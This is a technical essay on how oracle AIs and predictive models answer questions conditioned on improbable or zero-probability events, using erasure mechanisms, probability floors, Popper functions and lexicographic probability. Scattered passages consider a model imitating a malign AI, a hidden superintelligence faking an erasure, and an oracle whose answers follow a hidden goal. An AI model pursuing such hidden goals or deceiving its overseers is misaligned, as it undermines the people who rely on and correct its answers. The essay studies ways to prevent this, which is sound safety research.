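Training on recent data and then supposing a different past avoids that problem, but the training data of a model trained up to 2022 would show that there was no nuclear war in 2020. If people condition on one, the model may infer that the report of the war is fiction or that a superintelligence has tampered with the past. The model's own existence is also evidence about how history went, so its predicted pasts may be skewed towards ones that lead to its creation. Predicting the past also doesn't lower the probability that the model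 is in a simulation, which separately limits how improbable a usable condition can be.

The simplest remedy is to choose a less improbable condition. Hubinger and colleagues suggest listing conditions from most to least probable, measuring how good the model's output is under each, and stopping once it no longer improves. If a model can't solve the alignment problem, conditioning on somebody having solved it won't improve the output, but will still make it more likely that the model predicts text written by an AI. Hubinger and colleagues think careful conditioning might work for anything that some conceivable group of people could achieve. Beyond that level, any condition would make an AI the likely author.

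Users can also split a problem into parts and run many predictions in parallel, each under a fairly probable condition. If each run independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of imitating a malign AI, 1,000 runs have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The runs may not be independent, though. If the model assigns a probability of 0 or 1 to malign AIs existing and only the users are unsure, then either all the runs imitate one or none do, and extra runs add no risk.

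### How people react to a near-miracle

Even when the oracle draws no strange conclusions from an improbable event, the people in the world it predicts may do so. Christiano gives the example of a button that is supposed to work 99.999999% of the time. If it failed, people would probably panic and turn the machine off anyway, so a forecast conditioned on the failure would describe the panic.

In *Humans get different counterfactuals*, Armstrong considers a signal that switches an AI on. The AI reasons about what would happen if the signal failed, an event of tiny probability ε. He worries that people might react to the failure by deciding that all their models of the world are wrong, or that they might feel embarrassed and switch the AI on by hand. He proposes a two-stage signal to prevent these reactions.

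In his design, the signal first has to pass a stage that blocks it 1% of the time. Only then does it reach the stage that blocks it with probability ε. People can't tell which stage blocked it, though the AI can. When the signal fails, the probability that the first stage was responsible is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99ε) ≈ 1 − 100ε.

If ε is one in a million, people are 99.99% sure they are seeing the common failure. They stay calm, and since a 1% risk is worth preparing for, they may have insured themselves or committed in advance not to try again. The AI still reasons about the rare failure, but in a world where people behave as they would after the common one. Armstrong notes that the method is unsuitable if the rare failure is very dangerous, because people would treat a disaster as routine.

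The two-stage signal solves only the problem of human reactions. The AI still conditions on an event of probability ε, so any bizarre explanation for that event is as likely as before. If the first stage already hides 1% of the answers, the designer of an oracle can simply use those cases as the erasure event. People still see nothing remarkable, no more answers go unread, and the oracle conditions on an event with probability 1 in 100. The second stage is useful only if another part of the design requires the special event to be rare.

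### Several erasures in a row

A moderate erasure rate protects a single question but may not protect a series. Suppose a user repeats her question whenever an answer is erased. To predict a world in which she never gets an answer, the oracle has to suppose that all N of her attempts fail. If each answer is erased independently with probability ε, this has probability εᴺ, while the probability of a single fault that erases every answer stays the same as N grows.

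When ε is 1 in 100, a few repetitions reach the floor. The table gives the odds for two possible floors, 10⁻¹⁰ for a fault and 10⁻⁶ for a hidden superintelligence.

| Erasures in a row (N) | Probability by chance alone | Odds of a fault against chance | Odds of a superintelligence against chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 to 100 million | 1 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 1 million | 1 to 100 |
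| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 1 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 to 100 | 100 to 1 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 trillion | 100 to 1 | 1 million to 1 |

The forecast also includes the user's behaviour. A user who has lost five answers in a row is likely to be frustrated, and may do things she would never have done if she hadn't asked.

Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid users to repeat an erased question. They also allow several questions to share one erasure event, with a reward that is the sum of all the scores if the event happens and zero otherwise. This keeps the condition from becoming extremely improbable. Suppose a shop wants a sales forecast every day for a year, with no forecast affected by any of the others. With a separate 1% draw each day, the oracle would have to condition on erasure on all 365 days, which has a probability of about 1 in 10⁷³⁰.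 With a single draw for the whole year, the probability is 1 in 100. The average share of unread answers is the same, but the shop has a 1% chance of losing the entire year's forecasts.

### Estimating minute probabilities

For all these choices, the designer needs some idea of where the floor is, which depends on the oracle's beliefs rather than the designer's own, and the two may differ. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking a model how probable it considers a condition before using it. They expect this to work for predictions about the future, but to be much harder when the condition is an alternative version of the present.

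The designer can make the condition rarer in small steps and watch how the answer changes. In the factory example with all zeros, the exact answer is 0.69994 at 20 bits and 0.698 at 25 bits. A user would hardly notice the difference, but the distance from 0.7 roughly doubles with each extra bit, so the designer can foresee an error of about 0.06 at 30 bits. This method requires an oracle whose errors are smaller than the drift. The designer also learns nothing if the bizarre world happens to give the same answer as the ordinary one.

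The obvious alternative is to sample a model many times and count how often it describes a world with a hidden superintelligence. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that an event with probability μ turns up only about once in 1/μ ordinary runs. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁰, each example would take about ten billion runs.

Researchers have been looking for methods that need less computation, mainly to estimate how often a model does something harmful. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating such a probability from the network's structure, without finding an example of the harmful behavior. In its illustration, a disaster requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives 10⁻⁴⁰, but this assumes the features are independent. If a common cause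 occasionally activated all of them, the true probability would be far higher.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared estimation methods on problems with known answers. Using small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, they estimated how often random inputs make a particular word the model's top choice. The true probabilities lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each method had enough computing power for only about 100,000 runs. Importance sampling did best. It favors inputs that make the event more common, then weights each sample to correct for the change. In a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton reported that importance sampling still beat their methods for extrapolating from the network's internal activity, though those methods beat plain sampling.

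*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same test on models with one, two and four layers. Importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest events and so estimated their probability as zero. An older method based on internal activity avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The paper's own method breaks a tiny probability into a chain of larger ones, much as nine successive steps with a 1 in 10 chance each give 10⁻⁹. Its estimates were less biased but varied more from one word to the next.

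The new method did better than the older one, or about as well, when overestimates and underestimates counted roughly equally, but the older one could do better when underestimates counted for much more. Underestimates are much worse for a designer looking for the floor. An overestimate loses her more answers than necessary, but an underestimate may lead her to choose a condition so rare that the oracle describes a bizarre world, and she may not notice.

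Other recent work handles larger models or rarer events, but not yet both:

- *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) deliberately makes a model less safe, samples from it and corrects for the change. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.
- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, shift their sampling towards partly written texts that seem likely to lead to the rare event. They report better efficiency and reliability than plain sampling, on large modern models as well as small ones.
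- Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use no samples at all, and their advantage over sampling grows as the event gets rarer. Their networks are simple and untrained, with random inputs.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) follow estimation with a study of what the rare outputs look like. A designer could use this step to check whether a rare condition has made the model predict a strange world.

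These methods need a precise description of an event to estimate its probability, but the floor also includes bizarre explanations that nobody has thought of. Better estimation can therefore show that the floor is higher than a designer hoped, but it can't show that she has counted every explanation. This is another reason to keep erasures fairly common. At an erasure rate of 1 in 100, she only has to believe that the floor is below 10⁻⁵ to keep β under 1 in 1,000.

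### A predictor built for conditional questions

Bengio and colleagues recently proposed a predictor that uses ordinary conditional probability throughout. It learns to approximate the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from a fixed set of data, and it answers questions of the form "how probable is y, given x?". Nothing that happens after an answer is released affects that round of training. The ideal answer is uniquely defined whenever x and the data have a joint probability above zero.

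The design addresses the problem of the forged report by distinguishing facts from claims in the training data. "The strings matched" and "somebody wrote that the strings matched" are therefore separate statements, and a user can condition on the first. Bengio and colleagues specify what this sorting of the data must achieve but don't yet provide a procedure for it.

They also offer a limited guarantee against overconfidence. Suppose the predictor gives a probability above 0.99 where the ideal answer is below 0.98. If training brings the predictor close enough to the ideal on the questions users ask, the share of such mistakes falls towards zero. The predictor can still be badly wrong on individual rare questions, because they hardly affect the share. The guarantee depends on how often users ask a question, however improbable its condition, so it covers erasure questions if every query to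 the oracle supposes an erasure.

In principle, users could ask this predictor about the floor, since it can assess the statement "the probability of this hypothesis is below one in ten billion." But if its probabilities may be off by δ, it can't reliably confirm that statement unless δ is smaller than 10⁻¹⁰, and Bengio and colleagues leave the size of δ to future work.

A designer who can choose the condition can avoid most of this difficulty. She can replace the exact point on the dial with an arc covering a hundredth of the rim, which turns a null event into an ordinary one. She doesn't have that option if the users need every answer, as in an epidemic, or if they want to know what would follow from an event to which the oracle assigns zero or almost zero probability. The ratio formula gives no answer for a null event.

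## Popper functions: conditional probability as the basic notion

Suppose somebody marks one exact point in the left half of the dial and one in the right half. If the pointer stopped at one of these points, how likely is it to be the left one? Most people would say 1/2, but the ratio formula gives 0/0 because the pointer has probability zero of stopping at either point.

Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, makes the same argument with a dart and two points on a line. He concludes that the ratio formula can't be what conditional probability means, because there is a conditional probability here that the formula doesn't give. His argument requires only that this probability has some value, which needn't be one half. He would therefore reverse the usual order of definition, taking conditional probability as basic and defining the ordinary probability of A as the probability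 of A given something that is bound to be true.

### Why conditional probability might come first

Every dial has null events, however unbalanced it is. At most ten points on the rim can each have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can each have 1/100 or more, and so on. Every point with a positive probability belongs to at least one of these groups, so we could number all such points one by one. A rim has too many points to number this way, so most of them must have probability zero.

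Hájek accepts that intuitions about infinity often mislead us. For example, it seems wrong that there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, but it is true. One could object on these grounds that the question about the two marks has no answer. Hájek replies that a more advanced theory of probability also gives one half. Andrei Kolmogorov, the mathematician whose axioms made the ratio formula standard, developed that theory.

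A designer might object that an oracle, as a finite machine, can handle only a limited number of decimal places. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, answers a similar objection about human minds. He argues that a finite mind can consider any hypothesis of the form "this quantity is greater than p/q", where p and q are whole numbers, and that these hypotheses together determine an exact value. The objection is stronger against the erasure mechanism. If a sensor with limited precision triggers the erasure, the real condition is that the pointer stopped within a short arc, which has a positive probability.

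Hájek also discusses conditions to which we assign no probability. We can be confident that the ground in Moscow is wet if it is raining there, without having any view on how likely rain in Moscow is. Similarly, a user who asks what would happen if nobody read the answer doesn't seem to need an estimate of how often that happens. Easwaran finds these cases less convincing than null events, which he considers the strongest case for Hájek's view. Somebody with no opinion about the rain might have a range of probabilities for it rather than none, and the ratio formula could still give the same answer for each of them.

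Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, had a different reason for wanting such a theory. He held that a universal law, such as "all swans are white", has probability zero in an infinite universe, because it makes a claim about infinitely many things. But he still wanted a law's logical consequences to have probability 1 given the law, and the ratio formula leaves that probability undefined. He published a system that allows conditions with probability zero in 1955, and a simpler one in 1959. The basic idea is older, and Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, mentions that it may come from John Maynard Keynes's work in 1921.

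### The rules

A Popper function gives a number from 0 to 1 for every pair of statements A and C, which we read as the probability of A given C. Popper's own list has six rules, some of which serve to derive the logic of "and" and "not" from probability. Brickhill and Horsten (2016), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, use a shorter list, which in plain terms is:

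1. Every statement is certain given itself: P(C given C) = 1.
2. Unless C is impossible, the probabilities given C obey the ordinary laws. For example, P(A given C) and P(not-A given C) add up to 1.
3. Probabilities multiply: P(A and B given C) = P(A given B and C) × P(B given C).
4. If A and B are each certain given the other, then supposing A has the same effect as supposing B.

Under the multiplication rule, the chance of drawing two aces in a row from a well-shuffled pack is the chance that the first card is an ace times the chance that the second is an ace given that the first was. For Popper functions, the rule must also hold when C is a null event.

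The exception in the second rule covers impossible conditions. Let Z be a contradiction, such as "the answer was erased and was not erased". For any statement A, "A and Z" is just Z again, so it has probability 1 given Z. The multiplication rule then gives

1 = P(A and Z given Z) = P(A given Z) × P(Z given Z) = P(A given Z).

Given a contradiction, every statement has probability 1, and so does its negation. Koons (2025), in *Popper Functions*, includes this case in the addition rule: P(A given C) and P(not-A given C) add up to 1 unless every statement has probability 1 given C. Halpern instead specifies which conditions are permitted and excludes the impossible ones.

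This lets a Popper function distinguish possible events of probability zero from impossible ones. For a null event E, P(not-E given E) is 0 if E is possible and 1 if E is impossible. An oracle that used a Popper function could therefore reject queries with impossible conditions without also rejecting the query about the dial. But the rules don't determine which null events count as impossible, and, as Easwaran notes, they allow a function to treat a coherent null event like a contradiction. An oracle whose function treated the condition in the factory query this way would give probability 1 both to meeting the target and to missing it.

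The same thing happens if an oracle first learns for certain that there was no erasure and then has to suppose that there was one. If it gets its new probabilities by conditioning on everything it has learned, adding the supposition makes the full condition a contradiction. Hájek holds that the probability of tails given tails should still be 1 after a coin has landed heads. Easwaran doubts that this probability has a clear meaning, because we normally reason conditionally about things we haven't completely ruled out. He treats giving up a belief as a separate process that must come before conditioning. An oracle that is certain no real erasure ever happens may therefore need to set aside whatever made it certain before it can use a Popper function.

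### The device gives the same answer as before

Let C in the multiplication rule be something that is bound to be true. The rule then becomes

P(A and E) = P(A given E) × P(E).

If P(E) is above zero, we can divide both sides by it and recover the ratio formula, so every Popper function agrees with the ratio formula wherever the formula is defined. Hájek regards the formula as a constraint on conditional probability in these cases and objects only to using it as a definition.

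Popper functions don't change the oracle's answer for the 100-bit device, because the chance of all zeros is tiny but positive. The oracle still attributes the zeros to a fault and still answers 0.1.

She might think that a dial would help, because a working dial makes the erasure a null event. Suppose an erasure happens if the pointer stops at either of the two marks. A fault has a prior probability of 10⁻⁹, as before, and a faulty pointer jams at the left mark with probability 0.1. The total probability of an erasure is then

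P(E) = (1 − 10⁻⁹) × 0 + 10⁻⁹ × 0.1 = 10⁻¹⁰.

P(E) is positive, so the ratio formula gives P(fault given E) = 10⁻¹⁰ / 10⁻¹⁰ = 1. The oracle is now certain of a fault, and its answer about the factory is exactly 0.1.

If any background with a positive prior gives E a positive probability, conditioning on E rules out every background that gives it probability zero. Reducing the prior probability of a fault to 10⁻¹², or even 10⁻¹⁰⁰, therefore doesn't change the answer. Better engineering doesn't help here, though it helped a little with the random bits.

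### When E is null on every background

To avoid this, the designer needs a condition that has probability zero on every background with a positive prior. Suppose the only possible fault is a worn bearing, which makes the pointer stop somewhere in the left half, where no single point has a positive probability. The worn bearing has a prior of 10⁻⁹, and the electrical trouble that wore it out reduces the factory's chance of meeting its target to 0.1. Assuming there are no other faults is demanding, because it rules out every jam at a mark and every sensor that might report a hit regardless of the pointer. A single such fault, however improbable, would bring back the previous case.

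The erasure is now null whether or not the bearing is worn. Let r be P(fault given E). The multiplication rule requires that

P(fault and E) = r × P(E), or 0 = r × 0,

and every number r from 0 to 1 satisfies this. If the factory's chance is still 0.7 with a working device and 0.1 with a faulty one, the oracle's answer is

0.7 × (1 − r) + 0.1 × r = 0.7 − 0.6r.

An oracle with r = 0 answers 0.7, one with r = 0.5 answers 0.4, and one with r = 1 answers 0.1. The unchanged-background test requires r = 10⁻⁹, which gives almost exactly 0.7. All these oracles obey every rule of a Popper function.

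Easwaran works through the smallest example of this freedom. Statement A has probability 1/2, statement B has probability 0, and B is possible both with A and without it. The rules then allow any value for P(A given B), and choosing one determines all the other conditional probabilities in the example.

Pruss (2015), in *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities*, shows that the freedom is very general. Any two Popper functions defined on the same events, such as those of a trusting oracle and a suspicious one, can be combined into a third Popper function. The third matches the trusting oracle's function when that function gives the condition positive probability, and the suspicious oracle's when the condition is null. The two parts can only conflict in the multiplication rule, when C has positive probability but "B and C" is null. P(B given C) is then 0, so both sides of the rule are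 0, whatever probabilities the suspicious oracle assigns.

Two oracles can therefore agree on every question whose condition has positive probability and still answer the factory question differently, one with 0.7 and the other with 0.1. Testing them on ordinary questions can't show which oracle gives which answer. Training can't either, because an erasure with probability zero gives an oracle no incentive to be accurate. Pruss calls this disconnect a problem for Popper functions.

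Without further assumptions, the oracle's answer can be anything from 0 to 1, not just from 0.1 to 0.7. The narrower range assumes that the factory's chances within each background stay the same when we suppose E, which the rules don't guarantee either. The event "working device and erasure" is null too, so the probability that the factory meets its target given that event can be anything from 0 to 1.

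### Independence is no longer automatic

A designer might try to fix r by making the erasure independent of the device's condition. The usual definition says that H and E are independent if

P(H and E) = P(H) × P(E).

But if E is null, P(H and E) and P(H)P(E) are both zero for every H, so this definition makes E independent of everything, including a fault that an oracle might infer from E with certainty. E is even independent of itself, although P(E given E) is 1.

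When probabilities are positive, this definition is equivalent to P(H given E) = P(H), which is the unchanged-background test. Fitelson and Hájek (2017), in *Declarations of independence*, point out that such equivalences fail once we allow conditions with probability zero. They argue for using a theory like Popper's and rethinking much of the conventional wisdom about independence.

Popper functions give the designer a real advantage because they let her state the unchanged-background test for a null event and require it. She can't state the test with only the ratio formula, because P(H given E) is undefined. Requiring the test fixes r at 10⁻⁹, but she still has to add the test as an assumption of her own, because it doesn't follow from the rules or from the way the dial works.

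### Nested null conditions

The rules connect an oracle's answers to different null conditions. If one condition is narrower than another and has positive probability given the wider one, the multiplication rule determines the probabilities given the narrower condition from those given the wider one.

Suppose that an oracle gives the fault a share of 0.2 when it supposes that the pointer stopped at one of the two marks. At the marks, a working pointer is equally likely to be on the left or the right, while a worn bearing always puts it on the left. Given either mark, the probability of the left one is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. By the multiplication rule,

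P(fault and left mark given either mark) = P(fault given left mark) × P(left mark given either mark),

so 0.2 = P(fault given left mark) × 0.6, and the fault has a probability of 1/3 given the left mark. Given the right mark, it has a probability of 0.

| Condition | Probability of a fault | Oracle's answer about the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Either mark | 0.2 | 0.58 |
| Left mark | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| Right mark | 0 | 0.70 |

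The answer for either mark is the weighted average of the other two answers, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.58. In general, the answer for "either of two exclusive conditions" has to lie between the answers for each. An oracle that answered 0.7 for either mark but 0.5 for each mark alone would break the rules, and an auditor could detect this with three questions. But the auditor could not tell whether 0.2 was a sensible share for the fault, because an oracle that started from 0.9 could be just as consistent.

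The connection also fails if the narrower condition is null given the wider one. If a second dial must also stop at an exact point, the rule again reads 0 = r × 0, and the fault's probability given both coincidences can take any value. A user who supposes a series of null erasures, each null given those before it, may therefore need a new assumption at every step.

With infinitely many alternatives, even the averaging can fail. Given only that the pointer is in the left half, the worn bearing has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Using Pruss's construction, we can keep this probability but take the answers for null conditions from a suspicious oracle that gives the worn bearing a probability of 0.9 at every exact point in the left half. The combined oracle then makes a fault almost impossible given that the pointer is in the left half, even though conditioning on the exact point, whichever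 it is, would raise the probability to 0.9.

Conglomerability is the requirement that rules this out. Easwaran explains that if conditional probability depends only on A and the condition, it must violate conglomerability somewhere once there are infinitely many possibilities of this kind. He considers Popper's system inadequate for general use in science. He discusses another account, which satisfies conglomerability by making the probability also depend on the set of alternatives the condition belongs to.

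### Should the rules leave r open?

Defenders of Popper functions can reply that a logic of supposition should not settle how likely a worn bearing is. The ordinary laws of probability don't settle it either, since they allow a prior of 10⁻⁹ or 0.5 for the fault, and nobody considers them defective for that. Popper wanted a calculus for deriving some probabilities from others, with the starting values coming from elsewhere. On this view, r is one more starting value, and the axioms should not fix it. Hájek's argument also requires only that conditional probabilities given null events exist, and he doesn't insist that the present axioms are final.

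Logically, the comparison with priors is fair. Brickhill and Horsten worry that the values of a Popper function could be arbitrary. They answer by matching each Popper function closely to a function in a richer theory of probability, which supports treating them all as genuine probabilities. Because the match covers every Popper function, it gives no reason to prefer one value of r to another.

But a poor value of r is harder to correct than a poor prior. If an oracle starts with too high a prior for worn bearings, inspecting a few thousand bearings will lower it. The same inspections may leave r unchanged, because the rules don't connect P(fault) with P(fault given E) when E is null. The designer also can't expect to check the oracle's answer against a real erasure, since the erasure has probability zero.

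She can write r = 10⁻⁹ into the specification if she has grounds for it. If she trains an oracle without specifying r, the value it uses will depend on habits it learned from other questions, or on any hidden goal it has.

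## Lexicographic probability: ranked layers of belief

Instead of choosing r directly, a designer can specify the order in which the oracle should use its explanations. A lexicographic probability system is a ranked list of probability distributions, p₀, p₁, p₂, …, over the same possible states of the world. The oracle starts with p₀ and uses a lower distribution, or layer, only where those above it give no answer or result in a tie, much as the second letter of a word affects its place in a dictionary only among words with the same first letter.

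Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, give the example of a die. The top layer, p₀, gives each of the six faces a probability of 1/6. The next layer gives each of the twelve edges 1/12, and the last gives each of the eight corners 1/8. Somebody with these beliefs expects the die to land on a face, but already has a probability for each edge in case it comes to rest on one. *Lexicographic probabilities and equilibrium refinements* applies these layers to games, treating them as a player's primary theory of how the game will go, her secondary theory, and so on.

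### Conditioning and choosing

To condition on E, the oracle drops every layer that gives E a probability of zero and applies the ratio formula within each remaining layer. These layers keep their order, and the oracle takes its answer from the first one. If no layer gives E a positive probability, conditioning is undefined here too, as Halpern notes, so the list has to be long enough to cover every condition that users might suppose.

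The leading layer need only give E a positive probability, however small. *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2022) describes a coin that should land on heads or tails. In the second layer, it lands on one part of its edge with probability 7/8 or on a thinner part with probability 1/8. In the third layer, it lands on one of two marked spots. Suppose we learn that the coin landed either on the thin part or on a marked spot. The second layer gave this a probability of 1/8 and the third gave it 1, but the second still leads because it comes earlier in the list. We should therefore be certain that the coin is on the thin part.

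A person choosing between options compares their expected utility in p₀, and looks at p₁ only if they tie. Blume and colleagues give an example with two bets on the die. The first pays v if the die shows a 1, and the second pays $1 if it shows a 2 or lands on any edge. No value of v makes her indifferent between them. If v is $1.01, she takes the first bet because it is better in p₀. If v is exactly $1, both bets are worth a sixth of a dollar in p₀, and she takes the second because it also pays on edges.

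### What the layers were for

Blume and colleagues wanted a theory of choice that supplies a conditional probability for every possible event. They also wanted it to rule out choosing a weakly dominated act, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and is worse in at least one state. Standard expected-utility theory, which uses a single probability distribution, guarantees neither. For example, suppose two insurance policies have the same price and cover, except that one also pays out if the pointer on a dial stops at an exact point. Under the standard theory, the policies are equally good because that event has probability zero. A person with ranked layers of belief takes the extra cover, provided that some layer gives the event a positive probability.

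Banning events of probability zero would have achieved both aims, but Blume and colleagues considered this too restrictive for game theory. A player may be sure of her opponent's next move without wanting to rule out the others. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler explain in *Admissibility in Games* (2008) that layers let her include an unexpected move and exclude it at the same time. She includes it by giving it some weight, and excludes it by making that weight infinitely smaller than the weight of the move she expects.

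Blume and colleagues weaken the Archimedean axiom. Suppose somebody prefers x to y and y to z. According to the axiom, she should still prefer x to y if we add a small enough risk of getting z instead of x, and should still prefer y to z if we add a small enough chance of getting x instead of z. Her preferences between the die bets break this rule. When v is $1, she prefers the bet that also pays on edges. But if we add any risk that this bet pays nothing, even one in a million, its value in p₀ falls below a sixth of a dollar and she switches to the other bet. Blume and colleagues therefore require the axiom only for acts that differ in a single state.

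They also strengthen the axiom of state independence. A person must rank any two prizes the same way in every state, including states that the standard theory lets her ignore. Every state therefore has a positive probability in some layer, so conditioning always gives a result.

Some theories also require that no two layers give positive probability to the same state. *Lexicographic beliefs and assumption* (2016) objects that this requirement has no compelling justification in how people behave. The requirement is easy to meet in the oracle's case because each state can specify whether the device is faulty, so no state covers both a working and a faulty device.

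### Ranking the explanations for a null event

In the worn-bearing example, the pointer has probability zero of stopping at either mark, whether or not the bearing is worn. The states need to record only where the pointer stops (left mark, right mark or elsewhere), whether the bearing is worn, and whether the factory meets its target. If p₀ covers all the ordinary stops, it drops out when the oracle supposes E. The answer then depends on the layers in which the designer has put the two ways E could happen.

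| Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Probability of a fault given E | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working device and E | Fault and E | 0 | 0.7 |
| Fault and E | Working device and E | 1 | 0.1 |
| Both, with share r for the fault | None | r | 0.7 − 0.6r |

Each row also gives a permissible Popper function, so the ranking expresses the designer's choice without justifying it. Even the first row narrowly fails the unchanged-background test, because the fault had a prior of 10⁻⁹ and now has probability zero, though this changes the answer by less than a billionth.

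The same treatment would distort the oracle's answers when the backgrounds are ordinary. Suppose the farmers' cooperative asks about its harvest, with a null erasure, and the designer puts "dry summer and E" above "wet summer and E". The oracle then answers 100 tonnes, as if wet summers never came. To get 88 tonnes, she has to put both summers in the same layer and weight them 7 to 3 herself. Separate layers suit only backgrounds that she wants the oracle to ignore.

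Ranking can also handle a pointer that sometimes jams at the left mark. Under ordinary conditional probability, any positive prior for such a jam made a fault certain given E. The designer can avoid this by placing the jam in a layer below "working device and E". If she places it between that layer and p₀, the jam gives E a probability of 0.1, so its layer remains after conditioning on E and becomes the top one, and the answer is 0.1 again. The oracle must therefore treat a jam as infinitely less likely than a working pointer stopping at an exact point. An engineer who has repaired jammed pointers would not believe this.

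A hypothesis in a lower layer can still influence the oracle by breaking ties. With the squared-error rule, 0.7 has a better expected score than any other number, so the lower layers don't matter. But if the oracle may answer only 0.6 or 0.8, the two answers tie in the leading layer. The fault layer then breaks the tie in favor of 0.6, which is closer to 0.1. An oracle that writes text could face many such ties between equally accurate wordings, and a layer about a hidden superintelligence might then determine which words people read. Tie-breaking is also useful, since it could give an oracle a reason to be accurate about a null event. In the version by Dominiak and colleagues, lower layers don't affect a choice until the evidence has ruled out the layers above them. This prevents the unwanted influence but allows weakly dominated acts.

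### Demoting every bizarre hypothesis

The best argument for ranked layers concerns conditions that are extremely improbable but not null. Suppose the designer puts only working devices in p₀ and moves the faulty device, the hidden superintelligence and the simulators to lower layers. A working device shows 100 zeros with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is above zero, so p₀ remains the top layer after the oracle supposes E. The fault has probability zero in p₀ both before and after, and the answer about the factory is 0.7, compared with 0.1 under ordinary conditional probability.

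Without a probability floor, there is no crossover at 33 bits, and the answer would still be 0.7 with a million bits. The shop could also get its forecast for a year in which every daily answer disappears, however improbable that is. A superintelligence that would certainly fake the erasure has no advantage over chance, because its ability to do so counts only within its own layer. Designers could therefore make erasures so rare that users practically never lose an answer, as an epidemic requires.

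The demotion barely affects answers to everyday questions. Removing a hypothesis with a prior of 10⁻⁹ from p₀ changes the unconditional probability of any event by at most 10⁻⁹.

The layers protect only against hypotheses that the designer has moved out of p₀. Storms that cause both wet summers and erasures remain in p₀, so they still distort the harvest forecast, and people in the predicted world can still react to the zeros. One forgotten fault is enough to undo the arrangement. If p₀ contains a fault with a prior of 10⁻¹⁵ that produces all zeros one time in ten, then after 100 zeros the odds in favour of that fault are about 10¹⁴ to 1.

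The designer could list the hypotheses allowed in p₀ and demote everything else. She would no longer need to imagine every bizarre explanation, but the oracle would also ignore any ordinary explanation she forgot to list.

### An oracle that never suspects a fault

If the oracle also uses these layers to learn about the world, it can't recognise a broken device. Suppose it actually observes 100 zeros in a row. Its top layer gave this result a positive probability, so it stays certain that the device works and expects the next bit to be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and more zeros won't change this. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, describes the same rigidity in someone who is certain that a coin is fair: after 100 heads in a row, Bayes' rule still requires her to give heads a probability of one half on the next toss.

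Other kinds of evidence don't help much. Suppose engineers inspect the device, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting a fault that isn't there. An oracle with an ordinary prior of 10⁻⁹ for a fault would consider a fault about as likely as not after three independent reports, and almost certain after four. The oracle with ranked layers concludes that all the engineers are mistaken, because p₀ gives such mistakes a nonzero probability. It would drop p₀ only if it saw evidence that is strictly impossible with a working device, and real evidence rarely meets that standard.

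The problem also affects bizarre hypotheses that people want an oracle to notice. If a hostile AI did tamper with the world, an oracle that had demoted this possibility to a lower layer would explain away every sign of it as long as an ordinary accident could have produced the same signs.

One repair is to abandon a layer when the evidence is very improbable on it, even if it is not impossible. Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, models a person who follows Bayes' rule when she gave the news a probability above some threshold. When the news is less probable, she reconsiders her whole view of the world and selects the view that is now most likely, given its initial plausibility and how well it predicted the news. Dominiak and colleagues apply this to their coin, with starting weights of 1/3 for the second layer and 1/6 for the third. After a report that the coin is on the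 thin part of its edge or a marked spot, the second layer scores 1/3 × 1/8 = 1/24 and the third scores 1/6, so the person now believes that the coin is on a marked spot.

Dominiak and colleagues also consider a simpler rule, in which the ranking stays fixed but a layer can lead only if it gives E a probability above a threshold ε. If ε is 10⁻⁹, the oracle trusts the device up to 29 zeros and suspects a fault from 30 on. This is a sensible way to learn, but if the oracle treats suppositions the same way, its answer about the factory drops from 0.7 to 0.1 between 29 and 30 bits. The threshold brings back the probability floor, although the designer now knows exactly where it is.

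The oracle also needs to choose carefully which events it compares with the threshold. Any particular string of 30 bits is as improbable as 30 zeros, so an oracle that compared the exact string with the threshold would reject a working device whatever it showed. Weinstein warns against this and says the overall probability of abandoning a correct model must stay small. The oracle could, for example, apply the threshold only to a few patterns, such as all zeros.

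Such a change of mind breaks Bayes' rule, and an opponent could exploit it by offering the oracle bets that together guarantee it a loss. Weinstein shows that the guaranteed loss is at most the initial probability of a change of mind multiplied by the largest amount at stake. If the oracle changes its mind only after 40 zeros, which it initially gives a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, and never stakes more than $1 million, the loss is less than a millionth of a dollar. The inconsistency is therefore a poor reason to prevent an oracle from recognizing faults.

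### Learning with one set of beliefs and answering with another

A better reply may be to keep the demotion out of learning. The oracle would learn with ordinary probabilities, in which a fault has a prior of 10⁻⁹, and would rank its background hypotheses only when a user asks it to suppose something. This is an inference from designs that separate learning from answering, which were not proposed as a treatment for bizarre background hypotheses.

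When a query arrives, the oracle could move every background it currently considers less likely than one in a million to a lower layer before conditioning on E. This order is essential. At the start, the fault is below the cut-off, so the oracle demotes it and answers 0.7 even if the query supposes 100 zeros. If the device later actually shows 100 zeros, the oracle updates on them as usual and gives a working device a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. At the next query, it demotes the working device instead and answers 0.1, which is correct because the device is broken.

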